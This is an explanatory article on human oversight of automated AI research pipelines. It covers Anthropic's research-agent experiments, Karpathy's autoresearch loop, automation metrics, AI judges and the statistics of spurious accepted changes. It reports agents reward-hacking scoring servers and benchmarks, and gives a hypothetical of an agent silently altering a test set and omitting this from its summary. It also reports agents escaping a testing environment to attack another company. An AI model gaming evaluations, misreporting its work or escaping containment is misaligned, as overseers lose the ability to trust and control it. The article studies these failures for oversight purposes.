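# Human oversight of automated AI research pipelines

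## What an automated research pipeline is and what oversight of it means

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable or safer. It includes gathering data, devising training methods, writing and running the code that trains a model, and measuring the results. For most of the field's history, people did every step. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now give a growing share of the work to models they have already built, and connect these models so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. A repeating chain of this kind is an automated research pipeline. Human oversight of a pipeline means that people understand what it is doing and use that understanding to steer it. This gets harder as the pipeline produces more work than anyone can read.

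There is no settled list of the tasks that make up AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain odd results and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and collect datasets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by stage into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

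For questions of oversight, that second list needs two more stages. The first is evaluation, because scoring a result differs from interpreting it, and a wrong score misleads whoever interprets it. The second is adoption, when a result changes the code or model from which the next round starts and the experiment begins to have consequences. The six stages are then propose, build, run, evaluate, analyse and adopt.

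### One cycle, stage by stage

Take a made-up case. A developer wants a chat model that flatters its users less.

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code runner. The agent reads the results of earlier attempts and proposes to fix the problem by training the model on conversations in which the user is wrong and the assistant politely disagrees. It then passes on a plan with a hypothesis and a way to test it. AI systems can also rank such plans. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

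The same agent or another one then builds what the plan calls for, in this case a few thousand synthetic conversations and a training script. This stage scales easily. One employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made by hand.

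Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the script. A large training run takes more work because someone has to spread it over many machines and watch for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems do this. The run produces a trained model and many logs.

The next component, the evaluator, decides whether the work is good enough. It may be a person, a fixed program that computes a score, or a second AI model that grades the answers. Toner and colleagues describe AI grading as routine at massive scale, for filtering training data and for marking solutions to problems. The evaluator passes on a score, sometimes with reasons.

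An agent compares the score with those from earlier runs, reports a finding and recommends dropping the idea, trying again or adopting it. For example, it might find that flattery fell but the model now contradicts users who are right, and recommend trying again with half as many of the new conversations.

Adoption puts the change into the shared code, the training recipe or the model itself. A person may have to approve the change, and an AI system may check it first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer, built on the company's model Claude, that checks proposed changes to its codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The next cycle starts from the altered base. If the altered model also does the proposing and grading, a mistake that gets through at this stage makes it a worse proposer or a more lenient grader.

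### What it resembles

A coding assistant may run on the same model as a pipeline, but a person reads each of the assistant's answers and decides what to do with it, while in a pipeline the answer goes to the next component. In Anthropic's account of its own shift from assistants to pipelines, staff copied snippets out of chatbots from 2023 to 2025, then used agents that edited whole files, and by 2026 had agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

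Automated tuning is much older. An engineer lists the settings that may vary, such as the number of layers in a network, and gives a range for each, and a program tries combinations and keeps the best. The program can try only the settings on the list, whereas an agent that edits code can try others and work out why an attempt failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compare their research agents with evolutionary search, which mutates ideas and selects among them by score alone. If a run fails because the training values grow out of control, evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction, while an agent can read the log, correct the setting and run it again. They drew this lesson from development runs and did not test it at full scale. This flexibility also makes an agent less predictable than a tuning program, because nobody has a list of everything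 the agent could return.

A pipeline that involved no people at all would amount to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic defines this as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that it has not arrived and is not inevitable. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 uses the same threshold, full automation with no need for human intervention, and notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Delegation is nonetheless increasing quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal research work under only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

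People have long argued about whether partial automation will lead to full automation. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected something similar, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next. Others expected the gains to taper off, or people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. Still others cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain results that seem to contradict its view.

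### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The best-documented pipeline so far is an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, and researchers study this problem by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, getting some wrong, and the strong model learns from those labels. Researchers then measure how close the strong model comes to the performance it would have reached with correct labels.

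The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If, for example, the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 scores 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4%. PGR is negative when the student scores worse than its teacher.

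Wen and colleagues used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, partly to keep each training run under two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

The researchers then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work, each in a sandbox (an isolated workspace) from which they had removed the correct labels. The agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code, and they sent their predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent also received a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for inspecting a model's internals or thinking about reweighting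 the data. The agents then chose their own hypotheses and experiments. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Some of their methods are easy to follow. One estimates how often the weak teacher errs on each kind of example, corrects the labels by Bayes' rule, and trains the student on the corrected labels (PGR 0.78). Another, which struck the researchers as alien, keeps only the half of the training data where the weak labels best match how the strong model groups the examples internally (PGR 0.75).

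The comparison with the two humans somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The humans tuned known methods for a combined total of about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days, while the agents had 800 hours and were free to invent methods. The agents could also submit to the scoring server without limit, so the test set gradually became practice material, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. The researchers applied the top method to mathematics and coding problems, allowing changes to its settings but not its parts. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score is still double the human baseline. The second method they tested this way scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

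Wen and colleagues failed to transfer one method to a real product. When they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the cause was their crude way of extracting the model's preferences. Anthropic's plain-language account describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the technical write-up identifies it as the unreliable-witness method, which scored 0.78, well below the best. The best method was therefore apparently never tested in production, and one failed attempt with a different method is weak evidence either way about production use.

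People did more than set direction, which Anthropic later described as the only meaningful human role. They also picked the problem, the models and the data, wrote the scoring rule, tried to remove shortcuts from the datasets, and threw out entries in which agents had found ways to score well without solving the problem. The vague starting directions they gave the nine agents helped too. Without them, the agents soon converged on the same few ideas and finished at a little under three times the human baseline. Prescribing a workflow made the agents perform worse because it pushed them into full training runs before they had quickly tested whether an idea held up.

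This part of the human contribution may be shrinking. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) used agents built on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to repair one known fault in a model at a time, such as deception or flattery, and found that starting from ideas written by people did not improve the results. This is compatible with the April finding, because the directions in that study helped by keeping parallel agents on different approaches, not by telling them what would work. Both studies judged success by a measure fixed in advance, which many research questions lack.

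### The smallest version

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, released a far simpler loop called autoresearch in March 2026. It trains a small language model and has three main files. prepare.py downloads the data and contains the code that measures results. train.py contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may rewrite any of it. program.md contains plain-language instructions, which the person edits. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), prepare.py stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable. The same rule also bars the agent from changing how its results are measured.

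Each experiment trains a model for five minutes. The fixed code then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and the agent keeps or discards its change. This loop repeats about twelve times an hour. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the record of one run, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, including a smaller batch of examples per step, a short warm-up, higher learning rates and narrower attention windows. A longer run of 700 experiments kept about 20 changes and cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

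Most of those changes adjust numbers, which makes autoresearch similar to conventional tuning. *Paper-to-Agent + Autonomous Experimentation* (2026), a survey chapter on such systems, concludes that the agent mainly found known fixes that nobody had yet applied to this code. That seems fair, although the agent could change anything in the training file and no one had told it where to look.

| Stage | Anthropic's nine agents | autoresearch |
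|---|---|---|
| Propose | Each agent, from a vague direction that people wrote | One agent, from a person's instructions file |
| Build | Agents write their own training code | The agent edits one file |
| Run | Training runs of under two hours | Training runs of five minutes |
| Evaluate | A remote server computes the PGR | Fixed code measures prediction error |
| Analyse | Agents read logs and post findings to a forum | The agent reads the history of earlier experiments |
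| Adopt | People choose which methods to try on other tasks and on Claude Sonnet 4 | The agent keeps changes that lower the error |

The two differ in the bottom row. In Karpathy's loop, a kept change becomes the starting point of the next experiment without anyone intervening. Anthropic's agents borrowed code from one another just as freely, but their methods reached a Claude model only when people transferred them.

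### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define an actor's oversight of the research process as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Both understanding and control are necessary. Someone who reads every log but can't stop a run is only watching, and approving a change without understanding what it does isn't informed control.

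Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools available to provide it. The oversight people actually achieve can fall short of capacity because of cost or negligence. The oversight gap is demand minus what people achieve.

Suppose a pipeline produces 200 changes a week that someone ought to review. The team could review 120 properly but reviews only 80, leaving a gap of 120. More staff or better tools would take care of 80 of those. The team already had the means to review the other 40, so hiring would not help with them. Counting reviews is a crude proxy for oversight because it leaves out whether the reviewers understood what they reviewed. There is also no agreed figure for how much oversight is needed. Because actors weigh safety against speed and cost differently, Chan and colleagues look at how demand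 for oversight changes instead of its absolute level.

Automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have time to supervise. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that human colleagues do not, and a company can monitor an agent more continuously than any employee would accept. AI tools can also do some of the checking. Anthropic estimates from a retrospective test that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes than people, which would lower the demand for oversight.

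Automation could just as well widen the oversight gap. Agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per week, and each decision carries higher stakes if progress is faster. Agents may also make more errors than people do, or errors that are harder to spot. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that comes from writing it. If very few remain, that handful could end up making the choices about dangerous capabilities. Toner and colleagues add that competitive pressure leaves less time for review, and that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's models produce.

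The two lists are not evenly matched, because most of the narrowing effects depend on someone choosing them, while the growth in volume needs no decision. Spare hours can go into building more capable models, as Chan and colleagues note, and a log helps only if a competent person or system reads it. The strongest narrowing effect is the prospect of fewer errors, because that too would come without anyone's effort, but people would need good oversight to confirm it.

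The April experiment shows that the gap can be small under favorable conditions. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise those methods themselves. They don't expect this to last if training rewards only results, since nothing in the training would then keep the agents' work understandable.

### In the loop and on the loop

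A person is in the loop if the work cannot continue until they approve it, and on the loop if the work continues unless they step in. The practical test is whether the work stops when the person does nothing, for example because they are asleep or have forty other requests waiting.

Writing on automated research uses "human in the loop" more loosely than this. *Paper-to-Agent + Autonomous Experimentation* finds three meanings: approving risky actions beforehand, reasoning jointly with the agent on the same piece of work, and correcting its output afterwards. Approval beforehand fits the strict definition. Joint reasoning fits it only if the agent has to wait for the person. Correction afterwards does not fit, and if later work has already used the output by then, the person may not even be on the loop in any useful sense. Someone who starts autoresearch at night and reads the results in the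 morning is in roughly that position. At twelve experiments an hour, it runs about a hundred in eight hours.

If each five-minute experiment had to wait ten minutes for that person's approval, the loop would drop from twelve experiments an hour to four.

The same pipeline can have humans both on the loop and in the loop. Anthropic's researchers were on the loop while their agents worked and in the loop at adoption. During the work, they had a dashboard for following experiments and starting new ones. An approval step does not necessarily involve a human. In the August study, an automated review approves each method before it runs. This review is a gate because work stops there until a condition is met.

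## How the human role shifts from doing research to directing it

As agents take over the work inside a pipeline, the people who used to do it instead write instructions, read results, watch dashboards and decide what happens next. People often call all of this supervision, but the jobs differ a good deal in what a person can decide and how much of the work they see.

### Four roles

The developer who wants a chat model that flatters its users less is an executor when they do a task personally, such as writing the training script. Executors decide every detail and see everything that happens along the way, including crashes and strange examples in the data.

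A reviewer decides whether finished work is good enough to use. Reviewers see the script and perhaps the agent's reasons for writing it that way, but usually not the versions the agent tried and dropped.

A supervisor gives agents a goal, follows several of them at once, and decides when to redirect or stop one. The supervisor mostly sees progress reports and charts. The full record of any run may be easy to open, but nobody has time to open every one.

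The designer of the pipeline decides what the agents may access and change, which score counts as success, where work has to wait for a person, and what that person gets to read. Designers see patterns across hundreds of runs but may never read a training conversation.

One team can hold all four roles. In Anthropic's April experiment with nine research agents, the researchers were executors when they tuned the human baseline by hand and designers when they wrote the scoring rule. They were supervisors when they watched the dashboard and reviewers when they threw out entries that gamed the score.

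A designer's mistakes affect much more of the research than an executor's. An executor who mislabels a batch of conversations spoils one experiment, but a designer who picks a score that rewards any disagreement with the user spoils every experiment that relies on it. A reviewer who uses the same score will probably approve those experiments.

### Epoch AI's phases and automation scale

A person can be an executor for one task and a supervisor for the next, so measuring the shift requires a list of tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version. Epoch AI is a research organization that studies trends in AI, and its title refers to a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. That database is too coarse for this purpose, so Epoch wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies and sorted them into six phases:

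- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build** code and datasets.
- **Run** training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the public service working.
- **Analyse** experiments, models, deployments and other people's research.
- **Communicate** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

These phases only partly match the stages of a pipeline cycle, because Epoch based them on the jobs people do. "Decide" covers choices made before anyone proposes an experiment as well as the choice to continue afterwards. "Communicate" produces most of what a supervisor reads, though it isn't a stage of the cycle.

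Epoch then rated each task by how far current AI systems automate it.

| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1 | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The task, in the same way as before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks "under close human direction" | "still makes calls and stitches things together" |
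| 4, "leads" | Completes most of the task "end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5, "autonomous" | Completes the task end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for oversight. At level 3, a person has to combine the chunks of work, so they handle each one and learn how it works in the process. At level 4, AI leads and the chunks arrive already assembled, so the person has to make a separate effort to find out what is in them. They still approve the output, so they can still be in the loop, but they now supervise and review work they no longer do.

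Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and invites corrections. The list also describes research as people currently organize it. For example, Epoch notes that AI systems might not write a memo on key takeaways if they have other ways of passing findings to each other. Skipping the memo would complicate the measurement and remove a document that a human supervisor could have read.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

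Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counted lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. The figure probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

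Engineers at Anthropic have largely stopped writing code themselves. But knowing that Claude wrote the code tells us little about who made the decisions, because Claude writes it whether the engineer specifies each function in detail or types one vague sentence.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, comes closer to addressing who decides. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated the work was on Epoch's scale.

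The grader rated 26% of the research work done in August 2026 as "leads", meaning that AI did it under only high-level supervision. It rated none as "autonomous" and more than 90% as "collaborates" or higher, so around two thirds of the work was at "collaborates", where a person still makes the decisions. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry behind the measurement as a slide from collaborating to leading, with AI making consequential decisions such as which direction research should take. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

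The share was under 1% in February, and fuzzy ratings alone cannot explain so large a rise. But the 26% figure is uncertain, because Claude both gathered and graded the evidence, and two copies of a model may share the same blind spots. The figure also does not show which tasks Claude led. If they were mostly routine, people would have given up much less control than if they included choosing what goes into the next training run.

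An outside assessment suggests that people still lead the most important parts of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

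Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't take payment for this work, though the companies it evaluates give it access and free model use. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

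OpenAI instead measures the amount of agent work per person. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The figure counts running time in eight-hour days, so it equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, often with several agents running at once. Time spent on dead ends counts the same as time spent on discoveries.

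The ratio is more useful as a measure of supervisors' workload. Someone who spent all day checking agents' work would have about 19 minutes to check each hour of it. That is an average, and use is very uneven. OpenAI reports that the median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, while the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000 each.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch's phases, measuring it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Every kind of research activity grew between January and August 2026, especially technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. This is some evidence that people still make the plans, but tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a line of research takes only a handful of tokens while a training script may take thousands.

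The figures on intervention are better evidence that agents still need people. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own figures, that direction often includes intervening during the task.

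By contrast, Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, including on the hardest tasks. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges success, and one of its criteria is that the session required no corrections.

Fewer interventions can mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that people catch fewer of them. We can't fully separate the two using Anthropic's numbers, because when a user overlooks an error, the session counts as a success unless the judge detects the error. I would be surprised if inattention explained all of the 50-point rise, but it could explain part of it.

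People see only a small part of what agents do. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of these (one in 2,000), those with the highest priority, go to a human.

Colleagues may also see less of each other's work. OpenAI says that several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have had fewer visitors in 2026, and that one team has stopped holding them. Agents are good at fixing broken experiments, but researchers who brought a problem to office hours were also showing their experiment to a second person.

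### Who picks the better next step

If people direct research while agents carry it out, it matters whether people are still better than agents at choosing what to do next. Anthropic tested this on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

In each session, Anthropic found a moment at which the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

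Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's move had room for improvement, so the 64% alone does not show that the model has better judgment than the researchers. A fairly ordinary alternative would often beat anyone's decisions in a sample chosen this way.

To check whether the judge simply favored AI answers, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which suggests it did not.

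The two samples together also give a rough idea of how a model would do across a whole session. Let p be the share of a researcher's moves that are weak, and suppose that every move resembles one sample or the other:

model's overall win rate = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

If one in ten of the researcher's moves is weak, the model wins about 24% of the time. If half are weak, it wins 42%. It wins more than half the time only if more than 68% of the researcher's moves are weak, which seems unlikely for people Anthropic employs to do research. The calculation is crude because many moves are neither clearly weak nor clearly strong, and because the 20% is for the models in general while the 64% is for the best of them.

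Hindsight also affects both samples. The judge knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly in the first sample and could see what followed from the strong move in the second, but nobody had tried the model's suggestions in either. This probably biases the judgments toward the models in the first sample and toward the researchers in the second.

The improvement from 51% to 64% holds despite these caveats, because both models were tested on the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test also covers small decisions within an investigation, so it has little bearing on which investigations a company should start.

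A researcher could combine their own judgment with the model's by taking its advice only at weak moments, but Anthropic identified those moments by looking at how the sessions ended, which a researcher can't know partway through.

### Does setting the direction keep people in control?

Both companies stress that people still set the direction of research. It is tempting to conclude that people therefore remain in control, by an argument like this:

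1. People choose which problems to work on and which results to pursue.
2. Agents work within those choices and do little high-level planning of their own.
3. Whoever makes those choices determines where the research goes.
4. So people control the research.

The evidence above supports the first two premises reasonably well, at least for 2026. The third is much weaker.

One problem is that much of research consists of small decisions. Anthropic makes this point in response to the objection that Claude can't drive AI progress without good judgment about which problems matter. It replies that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Anthropic's argument is about speed, but it also applies to control. If agents do most of the fixing and retrying, they also make most of the decisions that shape the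 result. Anthropic adds that research judgment may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, in which case the first two premises would stop holding too.

The other problem is that the researcher may not have the information needed to judge the work. Suppose a researcher sets the goal of reducing flattery and each morning reads a one-page summary written by an agent. One morning, the summary describes three of the 40 experiments that agents ran overnight and recommends adopting the change tested in the second, which cut flattery by a third. It doesn't mention that an agent removed conversations about medical advice from the test because the scoring program kept failing on them, so the researcher approves the change without knowing this.

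This researcher chose the goal and decided which result to pursue, as the first premise requires. The second premise also holds, because no agent did anything that OpenAI would call high-level planning. But the researcher never got to decide whether to count medical advice, where flattery may do the most harm. The agents also narrowed 40 experiments down to three before the researcher chose anything, although nobody lied and every sentence of the summary may have been accurate.

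Chan and colleagues define oversight as requiring both understanding and control, and the researcher in this example has only control. The researcher needs a way to examine the evidence without relying on the agent's summary. Reading two of the 40 runs at random would give only a 5% chance of finding the altered test. Reading the full record of the run being considered for adoption would work far better, provided the researcher knows what to look for. A test set that agents can't edit would have prevented this problem.

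Agents can also act entirely outside the direction people have chosen, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. People were setting the company's research priorities in July when its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents got out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

The developers reasonably reply that people still make the most important decisions. OpenAI says people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems." A researcher may miss what happened in one experiment, but a model still can't reach the public or get a much larger training run without someone's approval. OpenAI has used this power. On July 20 it temporarily shut down the service its training ran on, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

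That is real control, and more than the researcher with the morning summary has, but it is coarse. OpenAI stopped training after it had discovered the problem, and a pause can't help with problems nobody has found. Stopping one activity can also free computing power for another. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

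The people who make these large decisions also depend on evidence about the models, and experts can disagree about how to interpret it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the report and a great deal of internal data. By contrast, an executive deciding whether to scale up a model will usually work from a few pages of evaluation results, and AI systems now do much of the grading for those results.

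## AI systems as judges of other AI systems' work

An evaluator's mistakes matter more in a pipeline than elsewhere, because the next round of research starts from whatever the evaluator passed. People can't grade thousands of experiments a week, so developers have given much of the grading to programs and other AI models. How well this works depends on how often a single evaluator is right, but just as much on how rare good ideas are and whether a second evaluator catches what the first missed.

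### Kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test: a program computes a score by a known rule | The work does well on this test | Whether the test measures what people care about |
| Hidden test: a fixed test whose contents the agents can't see | The work does well on cases the agents could not tune for directly | The same, and how much the agents have learned from earlier scores |
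| AI judge: a model grades the work, often against a written list of criteria | This model rates the work highly | Whether a competent person would agree |
| AI reviewer: a model looks for faults in code or a paper | The model found no serious fault | How many faults it missed |
| Human panel: several people compare or rate the work | These people prefer it | Anything they could not see or understand |

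These kinds often mix. Many fixed tests use an answer key that an AI judge wrote, so they reproduce the judge's biases.

Hidden tests become less reliable with use, because an agent can learn a little about the hidden answers from every score it receives. In its April experiment with nine research agents, which allowed unlimited submissions, Anthropic found that a cap on submissions suppressed reward hacking only when it was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

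A bug reported by an AI reviewer is much better evidence than a clean report. A person can confirm the bug by reproducing it, whereas a clean report may only mean that the reviewer didn't notice anything.

Human raters also disagree with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used six collections of essays, dialogues and answers that several people had rated. A single rater's grade matched the rounded average of the others' grades only 51% to 73% of the time, depending on the collection.

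### Why optimization finds the evaluator's mistakes

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure by a route its designers did not intend. Suppose a test for flattery contains only conversations in which the user is wrong. An agent could get a perfect score by training the model to contradict everyone. It could do this without intending to deceive, because it was told to raise the score. The resulting model may be worse than the original. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper on thousands of agent runs, allows for this by defining reward hacking as improving an easily computed measure while performance on the true objective stays flat or gets worse.

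A change can also score well by luck, for example because one training run happened to go smoothly. That isn't reward hacking, but a loop that keeps the highest scores will collect lucky changes as well as hacks. To see why, split each score in two:

score = true quality + evaluator's error

The attempt with the highest score out of many will usually have both high quality and a large error in its favor. If quality and error vary independently and both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead over the average attempt that comes from error is, on average,

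variance of error / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the quality of the ideas and the evaluator's error vary equally, half of the top-scoring idea's lead is error. Once the agents have found the easy improvements, the remaining ideas differ less in quality, but the evaluator is as noisy as before. When the standard deviation of quality is a third of the standard deviation of error, nine tenths of the lead is error.

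This calculation assumes that attempts are blind, but agents read their feedback and can work out what raises the score. In the April experiment, they found ways to do well on the mathematics and coding tasks without learning anything from the weak teacher. Anthropic used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to hack.

### What share of accepted changes are real

Suppose agents propose 700 changes, 14 of which (2%) help, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the good changes and only 5% of the bad ones. It then accepts about 13 good changes and 34 bad ones, so roughly 73% of the accepted changes are spurious.

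The same result is easier to extend when expressed as odds. Before any check, there are 49 bad changes for every good one. A check multiplies these odds by the ratio of its pass rate for bad changes to its pass rate for good ones. Here that ratio is 0.05/0.90, or one eighteenth, which leaves about 2.7 bad changes for every good one.

A second evaluator with the same rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, divides the odds that a passed change is bad by eighteen again. But if the second evaluator shares the first one's blind spots and passes 60% of the bad changes that got through, it reduces those odds by only a third, since it multiplies them by 0.60/0.90.

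| Checks | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 12.6 | 34.3 | 73% |
| Two, with independent errors | 11.3 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Two, with shared blind spots | 11.3 | 20.6 | 64% |

The designers of this pipeline could easily mistake the third case for the second. The extra evaluator would seem to be working, because they would see it reject about 14 bad changes and only one good one.

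The outcome also depends heavily on how many of the proposed changes are good. If 20% of them helped, only 18% of the changes accepted by one evaluator with the same rates would be spurious. If 2% helped, a single evaluator would have to pass only about one in 490 bad changes to get that share down to 10%. The 5% pass rate for bad changes won't stay constant if agents learn which ones pass.

Many spurious changes only add clutter. The danger is that people believe the pipeline has made 47 improvements when it has made 13, and that later work builds on reward hacks among the other 34.

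### Hidden tests in an eight-day run

Weco AI, which develops research agents, has tried hidden tests on AIDE², a loop that rewrites its own research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system ran for eight days without human help.

AIDE² consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent gets a fixed budget and edits code to raise a public score on tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-style puzzle. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's program, including how it searches and what it remembers. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions also do better on hidden data. The inner agent never receives the hidden scores, so it can't optimize for them. The outer agent receives their average as a single grade, and could still have found that grade's weaknesses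 over many rewrites.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Because the system had selected rewrites by grade, Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, so the gains were not just an artifact of the grade.

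The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of task absent from the run. Each agent wrote faster versions of small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast each program ran in isolation, and the researchers then tested how much of the speedup remained in real training runs. The starting agent hacked the measure in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 39% for an intermediate version, 32% for the final version and 39% for the production agent.

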